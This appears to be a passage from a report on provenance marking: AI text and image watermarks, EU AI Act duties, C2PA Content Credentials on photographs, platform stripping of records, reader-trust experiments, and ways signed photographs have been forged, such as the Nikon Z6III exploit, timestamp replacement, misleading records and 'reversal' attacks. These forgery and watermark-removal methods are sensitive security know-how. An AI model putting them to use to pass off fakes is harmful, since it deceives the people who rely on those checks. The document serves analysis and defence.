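The attacker doesn't need the secret key, or even to know which scheme the developer used. The proof assumes that the detector almost never flags unmarked content. Only a tiny share of the good answers to a request can then count as marked, so an attacker who can reach the others will probably end up with an unmarked one.

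Either assumption can fail, for instance where quality is hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues expect both to become easier for attackers to satisfy as models improve. But even where the theorem applies, removal takes effort, so someone only mildly embarrassed by the mark may leave it on.

Several large developers now use watermarks. Google has put its SynthID mark on the output of its commercial AI products, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text worldwide, using a version of Google's method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the idea. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would work equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey" for the weather. The watermark replaces the random number that normally decides between them with a choice based on a secret key and the preceding few words.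 The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether its words match the key's choices more often than they would by chance.

The method can mark text only where there is more than one good way to continue. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one good continuation, so the method can't mark it. The mark is therefore weak in code, dense factual writing and short passages. Anthropic expects it to survive light editing, but not a complete rewrite.

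Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers' own drafts might carry an AI signature if they use Claude to tidy up or translate them. Anthropic replied, in effect, that this depends on how much Claude changes. Claude chooses few of the words in a proofread draft, so the mark may not register, but a translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word. The detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If readers treat both as "written by AI", press officers will be in the same position as the photographers.

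### What EU law requires

The EU has made marking compulsory, so the holder no longer decides whether to add a mark. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on AI-generated content* sets out the separate duties that Article 50 of the AI Act gives to providers and deployers. Providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, must mark their output in a machine-readable way so that it can be detected as AI-generated. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must disclose deepfakes and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They need not disclose the text if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper that meets both conditions can avoid the trust penalty.

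The duties took effect on August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a four-month grace period on marking for generators already on the market by then, and it ended on December 2. A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

She also quotes the limits of the duty. Marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as is technically feasible, allowing for cost and the state of the art. Given the theorem, a stricter standard would have been hard to meet. The law also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in. This would exempt many retouched photographs, provided developers and platforms agree on which edits qualify.

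A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, gives more detail. It acknowledges that no single technique can meet all the requirements, as Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) reports, so it generally calls for at least two layers of marking. IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) says that in practice these are signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, and that C2PA is the only existing technology that fits the code's description of the metadata. Providers must also offer a way for others to check the marks.

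The code makes an exception for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata and needs only a watermark. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) doesn't need even that. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts.

By November 18, 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply, while others must convince each country's regulators that their own methods are adequate. The companies that add the marks therefore have an incentive to do it properly, even though many recipients of the content would prefer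 it unmarked.

### What marks can do when some people remove them

Labels on AI-generated content are more useful when its makers did not mean to deceive anyone, because they will not stop someone who is determined to spread a fake picture as news. Suppose a satirist posts an AI picture of a flooded parliament on a page that makes the joke obvious. Someone saves it and sends it to a family chat without the caption, and a cousin takes it for news. Nobody wanted to hide where the picture came from, but nobody would have made an effort to preserve that information either. A watermark would still survive, and an app that checks for it could warn the cousin.

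Even a modest $R$ is enough for indifferent parties like these to keep the mark. Anthropic's mark also contains nothing that identifies the user, which eliminates one possible reason for an otherwise indifferent person to remove it.

Susser and colleagues propose a use for watermarks that still works if some are removed. They compare it to wastewater testing, which lets epidemiologists estimate how far a disease has spread in a town without identifying who is ill. A music service or an archive of scientific papers could likewise use watermarks to estimate how much of its content comes from AI, without judging any particular song or paper.

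*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why it is risky to judge individual documents by a detector's result. Suppose one document in 1,000 has a watermark, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Among a million documents, it flags 900 correctly and 999 wrongly. If a platform punished everyone it flagged, more than half of those punished would be innocent.

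The total is much more informative. If $s$ is the share of documents flagged, $t$ the share of marked documents that the detector catches and $e$ its false-alarm rate, then the share $a$ that is really marked is

$$a = \frac{s - e}{t - e}.$$

Here 1,899 flags in a million give $(0.001899 - 0.001)/(0.9 - 0.001)$, or 0.1%, which is correct. Random variation would move the estimate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. But the detector's error rates have to be right. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.2% instead of the assumed 0.1%, the estimate would double.

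Mistakes about false alarms affect the estimate less when marked content is common. If 20% of the documents have a watermark, the same mistake moves the estimate only from 20% to 20.1%. Susser and colleagues add that providers control how the mark is embedded and detected, which makes error rates easier to establish than in wastewater testing. Phan and colleagues caution that duplicates and near-copies make a collection less informative than its size suggests.

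Removal lowers the estimate by a predictable amount. If a third of holders strip the mark, a platform where 20% of the content originally had one will measure about 13%. Both figures exclude output from generators that don't add watermarks. But as long as the share of AI content that goes uncounted in these ways stays roughly constant, the platform can still tell whether AI content is growing, and how fast.

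## Signed photographs, which publishers want to keep

The newspaper with the flood photograph wants to keep the signed record of the photograph's origin. The main standard for such records is Content Credentials, from the C2PA coalition. Its steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, and the coalition has more than 400 other members, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. But several other parties handle the photograph before it reaches the reader, and some have little reason to preserve the record.

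### From the shutter to the reader

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to attach Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Canon, Nikon and Sony have since made such cameras too. If the newspaper's photographer uses one for the flood picture, the record builds up like this:

1. The camera writes a set of statements about the picture, which the standard calls assertions. They give the time, the camera model and perhaps the location. One assertion holds a hash of the image file, leaving out the part where the record itself will go, because a record can't contain its own hash.
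2. The camera hashes each assertion, lists those hashes in a "claim" and signs the claim with its secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together make up the *manifest*, which the camera stores inside the file along with the certificate for its key.
3. The photographer crops and brightens the picture in Photoshop. The camera's hash doesn't match the new file, so Photoshop adds a second manifest with a new hash, a list of the edits and its own signature. It keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history.
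4. The newspaper adds its name. Under the current rules only hardware and software can sign a manifest, so the newspaper signs a separate identity assertion with a certificate of its own.
5. The reader's software starts with the newest manifest. It checks the hash against the file, then the signature, then whether the certificate leads back to an authority on its trust list.

*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a review for the World Privacy Forum, describes three grades that a manifest can receive. It is "well-formed" if it follows the format, "valid" if the signature and hashes are also correct, and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's list. The images that Nemecek and colleagues signed under their own root would not be graded "trusted". To get onto the list, a product has to pass a conformance programme that opened in June 2025. If a camera is found to sign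 pictures it didn't take, as a Nikon model was in 2025, the issuer can revoke its certificates.

IPTC keeps a separate list for publishers' identity certificates. It checks that an applicant publishes news, but doesn't judge the quality of that news.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis, points out that the specification guarantees detection of changes only in certain parts of a file. Editing also weakens the link to the camera. After the crop, the camera's signature is still valid, but its hash matches the original file, which the newspaper has not published. The reader has to rely on Photoshop's record that the published version is the camera's picture with only a crop and some brightening.

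### Apple's reference copy

Apple addresses this problem by keeping a copy of the original that nobody can alter. Apple (2026) introduced this feature, Apple Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September. The user has to opt in and take the picture in Reference mode. The sensor signs the data it captures, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers develop the data into a reference image. The owner can still edit the main photograph, and the Photos app shows it side by side with the reference image. Other developers can add the same comparison to their own apps.

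C2PA gives the viewer a description of the edits, which can be accurate without revealing much. "Cropped" could mean that the photographer trimmed some empty sky or cut out the man holding a hose. A reference image would show which. The viewer no longer has to trust the editing software, but does have to trust Apple's sensor and servers.

A photographer may have good reasons not to share the reference image, since it presumably shows anything he cropped or blurred to protect someone. The feature is also limited to phones starting at $1,199, and at launch it was unavailable in China because of regulatory requirements. People in the EU could develop and view reference images but not capture them with the new phones.

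### What publishers gain

Several news organisations have decided that signing is worth the effort. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts. The BBC has tried showing credentials on a small number of articles, and its head of news at the time, Deborah Turness, called this kind of transparency "more important than ever", according to BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust*. Canon offers its signing system specifically to news organisations.

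Most of the cost $C$ comes from adding signing to a newsroom's systems. IPTC reports that a publisher's identity certificate costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year. For a large newspaper, that is very little per picture.

Governments have a similar motive, because people impersonate them. In October 2026 the UK government announced a trial of credentials on some of its digital content. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* explains that the public, journalists and fact-checkers can use a free tool to check whether an item came from an official channel and whether anyone has edited it. This could help someone who doubts a real announcement, but it won't do much to expose a fake one until the government signs nearly everything.

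A signed record might also help in court, though less than one might expect. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a photograph must present enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. Often a witness who saw the scene meets this requirement by testifying that the picture is accurate. Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have allowed a written certificate from a qualified person to replace live testimony on authenticity. The certificate can state that a record came from a system that produces accurate results, or that a copy matches the original by "digital identification", which usually means matching hashes. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

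A camera's signature doesn't satisfy either rule without that certificate, but it could make the certificate easier to write. The camera signs a picture when it takes it. Investigators already use hashes, but they typically compute them when they collect a device or copy a file, so a hash can't show anything that happened earlier. The signature's advantage matters most when the photographer can't or won't testify, and is small for a newspaper whose photographer is willing to appear.

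### Photographers who don't want to be identified

The protest photographer in the model would pay $40 a picture to avoid revealing where he was. Kaye and Dixon give reasons to take that cost seriously. They quote an election specialist who tested C2PA on an observation mission and warned of "the threat of persecution through metadata", because the data can identify a particular smartphone and its owner. The coalition's own study of possible harms considers countries where the government issues every citizen a digital certificate. If journalists had to sign their work with those certificates, the state could use the signatures to find and persecute them.

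The coalition has tried to reduce the risk. In its specification, it tells developers to let creators choose whether to include personal identifiers or location. In January 2024 it removed human identity from the core standard, so the manifest describes how a picture was made but not who made it. But it can't force anyone to build products this way. In February 2024 a separate group began work on an optional identity standard that lets creators link a picture to a driver's licence or a social media account.

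A holder can also redact a record, for example by deleting the location. The camera signed a list of the assertions' hashes, so its signature remains valid after someone removes an assertion. But Kaye and Dixon explain that nobody can redact the list of edits, and that the record shows a redaction took place and usually what type of information is missing. IPTC adds that many tools don't yet handle redaction well.

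IPTC therefore recommends a cruder method, "clean slate stamping". Just before publication, the newspaper strips every existing manifest from the picture and adds a new one containing only the information it is willing to vouch for. The photographer proves who he is to the newspaper and stays anonymous to everyone else. He gives up almost no privacy, provided he trusts the newspaper to keep his identity secret.

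So publishers who follow this advice will deliberately replace the camera's mark with their own. Readers who already trust the newspaper lose little, but those who suspect it of faking pictures lose the only evidence that didn't depend on its word. The newspaper can still keep the camera's original in case of a dispute.

The method also doesn't help a bystander who films a police shooting and posts the video herself. Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly at Getty Images, says in IPTC's guide, "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." That is a little too strong, because if a manufacturer gave each recording a new key, a signature could show that one of its phones took the video without showing which one. But the location, the time and the video itself could still identify her.

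### Platforms that drop the record

When the newspaper posts its picture on social media, the platform becomes a holder too. It usually makes a smaller copy of the file, and preserving the manifest in that copy takes extra work. IPTC argues that the platform would benefit, because it could label AI content automatically, tell verified publishers from unknown sources and give users a reason to trust what they see. Most platforms, however, have behaved as if they were indifferent to whether the manifest survives.

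The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried Content Credentials. All eight platforms stripped the credentials. Only YouTube told users that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see. The owners of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn sit on the steering committee of C2PA, the group that develops the Content Credentials standard.

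Platforms have since become better at reading the record. In October 2025, Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, found that five platforms correctly labelled 169 of its 516 AI-made posts. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded files from ten AI tools that September for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), the audit that LeeYouk cites. The table breaks down their overall rate of 61% by platform.

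| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | AI content labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| YouTube | about half | 63% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | not tested |

The audits used different files, and the later one had only 8 to 17 uploads per platform, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Instagram's increase from 14% to 82% is still hard to attribute to chance.

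But a platform can read a record without passing it on. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files again, almost the only original signals left were those that Google's and OpenAI's own detection tools could find. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a new credential recording its own AI label.

These tests used AI-made files, but a platform that deletes manifests on upload will also delete the one from the newspaper's camera. LinkedIn shows a "cr" pin on pictures with valid credentials, and users can click it to see who signed. But IPTC notes that the image on the page no longer contains the manifest, so users can't check it independently. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that platforms could adopt the standard tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it". IPTC promotes the technology, but the tests support his claim, because platforms that can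 read a manifest well enough to label a picture could also preserve it.

### Why so few news pictures carry a record

The record is usually missing from news sites too, so platforms are not solely to blame. In *C2PA content credentials*, IPTC reports four rounds of checks for manifests in images from websites, made between May and July 2026. The share of images with a manifest was 0.09% in the first round and 0.22% (15 of 6,845) in the latest.

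Even among those 15 images, most were not what advocates of signed photography have in mind. Four came from IPTC's website. The other 11 came from seven news sites, and of those images OpenAI had signed six, Adobe three and Canva two. No camera maker or news publisher was among the signers. An Adobe manifest could contain an older one from a camera, but the OpenAI manifests show that AI tools had produced or altered those six images. A reader who found a credential on these news sites was more likely to be seeing AI output than a signed press photograph.

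AI companies add the provenance record automatically, but a newspaper has to make many systems cooperate and can lose the record even if it wants to keep it. Its website may produce several sizes of each picture, and each size needs its own signature because it has a different hash. The content delivery network, a set of servers that stores copies of the site closer to readers, may then compress the files again or delete the metadata. According to IPTC, most of these networks have a setting to prevent this, but someone has to know about it and switch it on.

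### Recovering a lost record

A publisher can prepare for the loss of a picture's manifest by storing a copy in an online registry and hiding a watermark in the picture with an identifier that points to the copy. Software that later finds the stripped picture reads the identifier and fetches the manifest. Alternatively, the registry can store the picture's fingerprint and search for the closest match, which leaves the picture unchanged. IPTC says both methods can survive cropping, rotation, colour changes and screenshots.

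*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) judges that the best watermarks can carry such a pointer reliably. The experiment by Rijsbosch and colleagues supports this, since Google's SynthID watermark was among the signals that survived the platforms. The rest of the system is less developed. Kaye and Dixon found few registries in 2025, and registries can be expensive to run. Most watermarking methods are also trade secrets, because anyone who knows how a method works can more easily undo it. A verifier currently has to check the picture with each company's service in turn.

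Adobe has published its TrustMark method openly, which would let any verifier read the pointer. IPTC warns that an open watermark protects only against accidental removal, since an attacker could easily strip it. That would be a serious weakness for AI labels, but when the newspaper wants to keep the mark and the platform merely doesn't care, accidental removal is most of the problem. An open watermark may then be more useful than a secret one that is harder to remove. Wrong matches are possible, so IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail with the manifest so that people can check they have the right picture.

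### A ban on stripping

California has tried to change the platforms' incentives by law. AB 853, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, covers social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. From January 1, 2027, the act as signed forbids them from knowingly stripping provenance data or digital signatures that follow a widely adopted standard, where technically feasible. They must also tell users when reliable data show that AI made a picture or that a camera captured it, and let users inspect the data. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give buyers the option of recording provenance.

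The ban protects signatures and "system provenance data", meaning data that can't reasonably be linked to a particular user. Platforms may still delete a photographer's home address from a file. But a platform that currently deletes all metadata to protect its users will need to separate the two kinds of information, which requires redaction tools that are still scarce. The law's effect will also depend on what courts accept as technically infeasible.

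EU law is weaker on this point. The AI Act requires AI companies to mark their output, but the rules for platforms don't require any particular measure against stripping those marks. As Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, guidelines on elections recommend only that platforms keep AI labels when users reshare content.

### Whether readers notice and believe the record

Even when a record survives, most people don't see it, because browsers don't show credentials by default. A reader needs an extension, a checking tool or a website that displays them. When researchers show readers the information directly, it raises trust somewhat.

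In the largest experiment, reported in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed previews of news articles to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Some pictures had no credentials, while others had the logo alone, the logo with basic details such as the photographer and date, or a full panel that also explained the checks and edits. Participants then rated their trust in the news source on a seven-point scale. The average without credentials was about 3.9.

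The logo raised trust by 0.13 points, the basic details by 0.29 and the full panel by 0.50. In the United States the logo alone had no effect. Less trusted sources, such as *The Sun* in Britain, gained slightly more than trusted ones like the BBC.

These results probably overstate the technology's benefit, because the previews displayed the panel prominently, and people scrolling through the news may ignore it. The experiment also didn't test whether readers value the cryptography. Trattner and colleagues filled gaps in the picture details with their own text and used the same placeholder for the edits throughout. Participants had no way to verify any of it, so they were responding to a panel that looked informative. A dishonest publisher could presumably gain as much from a fake panel.

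A smaller experiment with 202 people suggests that few readers would open the full panel on their own. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues let participants click on a picture's C2PA label for an explanation, and the click rate was 4%. If a newspaper showed only the logo and 4% of readers opened a full panel, the larger experiment's figures would imply an average gain of about 0.14 points, barely more than from the logo alone. A publisher that wants the benefit should therefore put the details beside the picture.

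Many readers also misunderstood what the label covered. Forstner and colleagues tested the C2PA label and two of their own designs that graded the picture's record, and 44% of the people who saw any of the three thought it rated the article's trustworthiness. All three raised trust in the article, but none significantly raised trust in the picture. This is good for the publisher's $B$, but it means a genuine photograph could lend credibility to a false story printed next to it.

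A provenance record can also reduce trust in an honest publisher. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), an experiment with 595 people, found that provenance information often lowered trust. This was useful when the information exposed a composite picture, but incomplete or invalid records sometimes led participants to disbelieve honest media too. Of the 15 manifests in IPTC's crawl, one was invalid because the file had changed after signing, which usually happens when a delivery network recompresses it, and another because the certificate had expired. A newspaper that can't stop its own website from breaking the signature may be better off publishing the picture without one.

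## How signed photographs have been forged

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign pictures using the C2PA standard. Nikon offered the feature, part of its new Authenticity Service, mainly to media organisations and to creators who need people to trust their work. A week later, a photographer had made the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) reported on September 3 that Adam Horshack had made a Nikon Z6III sign a picture it had not taken. The camera can combine a new exposure with a picture already on its memory card, and it signed the result without checking where the stored picture came from. Horshack photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack" with a second Z6III that had no signing certificate, and the first camera then signed that picture as its own. A public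 checking tool accepted the signature. Later that month he got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the signed version was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

Horshack got the camera to sign a combined picture without stealing the key or breaking the cryptography. The camera acted like an assay office that tests the lid of a teapot and then stamps the whole pot. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* suggested that the camera either refuse to combine unsigned pictures or leave all combined pictures unsigned.

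Nikon confirmed the fault on September 4 and had suspended the service by the next day, when Nikon Rumors published the company's notice in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Later that month, Nikon told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. It revoked them in November, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*.

The suspension stopped owners from installing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until it next connected to Nikon's cloud service, which then deleted the certificate. A forger could therefore keep signing by staying offline, while honest owners who connected their cameras as usual lost the ability to sign.

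Honest photographers also lost the credentials on real pictures they had signed in those first days. Few fakes were probably in circulation, because few people use the standard yet, as Heise's *Photo news* observed. The service doesn't seem to have returned. It was still disabled on August 25, 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). The Z6III received another firmware update in October, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) don't include signing.

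### Four ways to forge without breaking the cryptography

A forger who wants a signed photograph can exploit any of these weaknesses:

- **A false scene.** The camera works properly, but the forger puts something fake in front of it, such as a screen showing an AI picture.
- **A fooled signer.** A genuine camera or program signs something it should not, as the Z6III did.
- **A misleading statement.** The signature is sound, but the record it protects gives a wrong impression of the picture.
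- **An unchecked revocation.** The issuer has withdrawn a certificate, but the verifier accepts it anyway.

In each case the signature is mathematically valid, so a stronger signature scheme would not help. The pug picture first passed as authentic because the signer was tricked into signing it. After Nikon revoked the certificate, the picture still passed with verifiers that did not check for revocation.

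### Why verifiers went on accepting the pug

C2PA's software toolkit could already check whether an issuer had revoked a camera's certificate, but the available checking tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed it. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic. Nikon had switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, but it could do little more because it had no control over other companies' tools.

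*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that in 2026, months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's Inspect tool still showed the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid. Another tool, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither tool indicated that the certificate had been revoked.

One reason is how C2PA expected revocation to work. C2PA's security notes for version 2.0 of the standard explain that a signer can obtain proof that its certificate is in good standing when it makes the signature. With a trusted timestamp recording the time, the picture stays valid even if the certificate later expires or the issuer revokes it. This makes sense for stolen keys, since a newspaper's pictures from 2024 are still genuine if a thief steals its key in 2026. But the Z6III's certificate was in good standing when the camera signed the pug picture. To invalidate that picture, revocation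 had to reach back to the launch of the service, which invalidated every genuine picture too.

The other reason is privacy. The standard makes revocation checks optional and permits only one method, in which the verifier asks a server about a particular certificate. Whoever runs the server can then learn that someone is examining a picture signed with that certificate. The standard forbids downloading the whole list of revoked certificates and searching it privately. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* argues that such lists would protect privacy better.

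Leaving out the check may not protect much privacy. In *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, McCollum (2026) summarises the same researchers' findings on checking tools. Public websites that verify uploads receive the whole file, its provenance record, the user's IP address and the exact time. Even tools that run on the user's device contacted a server once a minute during a session, which could show when and for how long an investigator worked.

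### A security analysis of the whole standard

The Nikon case is one example in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a much wider study by Enis Golaszewski and ten co-authors, published in April 2026 and revised in June. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. They examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, several checking tools, and the programme that certifies products. They also carried out the first formal analysis of the core protocols, describing the exchanges between signer, timestamp service and verifier mathematically and then looking for ways an attacker could make the parties disagree.

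They judged C2PA against five goals, only two of which C2PA itself claims to meet. They concluded that it fails all of them.

| Security goal | Claimed by C2PA? | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detect changes to the signed record | Yes | An attacker with a compromised key signs a false record, and verifiers accept it |
| Detect changes to the protected parts of the file | Yes | The same attacker alters the picture and signs it again |
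| Signer and verifier agree on the time of signing | No | An attacker replaces the timestamp |
| Verifiers agree with one another | No | Two tools gave opposite verdicts on Horshack's AI image |
| Detect changes to any part of the file | No | The researchers changed a picture's GPS location |

These failures are less serious than they sound. The two that affect goals C2PA claims each require a compromised key and a verifier that doesn't check revocation, so making that check mandatory would largely prevent them. The researchers added the other three goals themselves, but these are reasonable because readers who see a date or place in a checking tool will assume that the signature covers it.

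An attacker can change the date on a signed photograph by replacing its timestamp. The timestamp protects the signature and the signature protects the picture, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Someone spreading rumours might use this to make a photograph of last year's flood look newly signed. When the researchers altered the timestamp of a test image, checking tools displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

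Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the GPS position in a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover, so that owners can later remove it to protect their privacy. The researchers inserted a false position there, and a certified checking tool displayed it. They propose handling such deletions with additional signatures, which would leave no part of the file unprotected.

An honest holder's valid mark can also stop verifying over time. Arizona's Secretary of State signed an image in a pilot programme, and it passed verification in January 2025. A year later it failed, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers blame such failures partly on expired certificates. They also point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A mark that may not last that long has a lower $B$ for an election office than for a newspaper, which makes most of its money from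 a picture within days.

They also criticise C2PA's product certification. According to the study, it relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and nobody examines the source code or tests how the product works. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a January 2026 report from Microsoft, describes the programme more favourably, as a transparent, industry-wide assurance process. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, while Neal Krawetz, who co-wrote the study, is among the standard's most persistent critics. Both tools that gave opposite verdicts on the AI image were certified, which supports the critics on this point.

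The researchers say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, include several of their suggestions. But version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns and still did not require verifiers to check for revocation. As of July 31, 2026, C2PA's news page listed no reply to the study.

The study advises against relying on the standard yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That is good advice for anyone who would accept a "valid" result without further checks. A picture editor can do better by checking revocation separately and ignoring any location the signature doesn't cover.

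### Sound signatures on misleading records

A forger may not need a compromised key if the record can mislead. Nemecek and colleagues tested this with 500 images from Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image generator. They hid a watermark in every image to identify it as AI-generated, then made two validly signed versions of each. The record in one version listed an AI model as the image's creator, while the record in the other listed an edit by a program called PhotoEditor and left out the field for AI origin.

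When the researchers submitted two versions of an image to a public checking website, the site labeled the honest version as AI-generated and the misleading version as edited by a human. The site did not check for the watermark.

In the misleading record, Nemecek and colleagues omitted the field that declares AI origin, which the specification allows because it doesn't oblige signers to declare it. They describe this omission as the only difference between the two records, but they also replaced the generator's name with that of an editing program, and "created" with "edited".

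They propose checking the record and the watermark together. If a valid record contains no mention of AI but the pixels contain an AI watermark, the verifier flags a contradiction. They tested this on 3,500 files, made by processing each of the 500 images in seven ways: no mark, a watermark alone, a watermark with the honest record, and four variants of a watermark with the misleading record. In three of those variants, they first compressed the image, cropped it or simulated a screenshot. The joint check classified every file correctly, including all 2,000 with the misleading record.

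The perfect score depended heavily on the test conditions. The researchers had added the watermark themselves, so they knew which detector to run, and nobody tried to remove it. A real verifier would need access to many companies' detectors, and a forger who erased the watermark would leave no contradiction. The test also included no signed pictures without a watermark, such as an honest press photograph. False alarms on such pictures seem unlikely, however, since the detector raised none on the 500 unmarked images.

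A more serious limitation is that the researchers had issued their own signing certificate, and the checking website warned that it didn't recognise the issuer. The experiment therefore shows that verifiers don't compare a record with the pixels, but not that a forger could get a *trusted* signature on a false record. That is harder, since C2PA's official trust list contained only 26 certificates when the blogger Sean Goedecke looked at it.

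Nemecek and colleagues believe a forger could open a watermarked AI image in an approved product such as Photoshop, make a light edit and export it with a trusted credential that mentions only the edit. They did not test this, but it is plausible because the specification doesn't require editing software to look for watermarks.

### Making a real picture look fake

*Media Integrity and Authentication* uses the term "reversal" for attacks that make authentic pictures look synthetic, or synthetic ones look authentic.

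Suppose the newspaper's flood photograph embarrasses a minister who had promised that the town's defences would hold. A supporter opens the picture in an AI editing tool, erases a floating leaf and posts the result. The tool accurately records that AI modified part of the picture. If a platform reduces that record to an "AI" label, the supporter can point to the label and dismiss the flood as a fabrication. The attack takes almost no effort, because AI tools attach the mark automatically. The photographers who removed specks of dust before posting to Instagram got the same label on their pictures by accident.

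Microsoft's report recommends that checking tools show which part of a picture was edited, with a thumbnail of the original if possible. A reader could then see that the edit had removed only a leaf. This requires platforms to preserve the detailed record, which most have not done.

In a variation on the attack, the supporter leaves the original unaltered, feeds it to an image generator and asks for something very similar. The supporter then runs the output through an AI detector, which correctly reports that the new picture is synthetic, and cites the result against the real one. Microsoft's report concludes that the only dependable defence is a digital signature on the original. This gives the newspaper another reason to sign the photograph, and to keep the signed file even if it publishes a different version.

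The joint check that Nemecek and colleagues propose could give such attackers a new method. A real photograph with a forged AI watermark and a record that doesn't mention AI would look like the fakes the check is meant to catch. Adding the watermark would break the camera's signature, so the attacker would have to sign the picture again in an editing program. Anyone who saw only that copy would then get a warning about a genuine photograph.

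### False scenes

The easiest way to get a camera to sign an AI picture may be to display the picture on a good screen and photograph it. The signature correctly records that the camera took the photograph, so revoking the camera's certificate would punish the wrong party.

Heise disputes that this would undermine the system, because the record can also show who took the picture, where and when. Few people would be convinced by a photograph of the US president that a stranger took from a monitor in a distant village, but they would be convinced by one that a well-known agency photographer took outside the White House. This argument depends on details that many photographers have good reason to leave out and some publishers deliberately remove, and without them the verifier has to rely more on the camera alone.

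Camera makers can make this trick harder. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the camera captured a three-dimensional subject or a flat picture on a screen. The check works only for still images and would not detect a staged scene with real people.

A more technical forger could bypass the lens. Goedecke cites Krawetz's point that someone with a camera development kit can feed an image to a camera and make the camera behave as if it had taken the picture. Sensors that sign their own data, as Apple's now do, should make this harder.

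### When a verifier can be confident

Microsoft's report tries to establish which results from a checking tool deserve high confidence. Its researchers assumed that a company had created and signed the media in a secure data centre. They also assumed that it had added a watermark and stored a fingerprint of the content, with both pointing to a copy of the signed record. They then worked through 60 combinations of results that a verifier might get after various attacks and errors. Only 20 justified high confidence, and these came down to two situations:

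1. The signed record is still attached, the signer is on a trust list, and the hash in the record matches the file.
2. The record is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored copy of it, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

Both require an exact match. If a website has recompressed the newspaper's photograph, the watermark may still lead to the right record, but the hash will not match. A reader then knows that the picture probably derives from the newspaper's, but not whether someone has altered it. Microsoft's report advises against showing these weaker results to the public and would reserve them for forensic investigators. That avoids misplaced trust, but it would leave most pictures on today's social media with no result to show.

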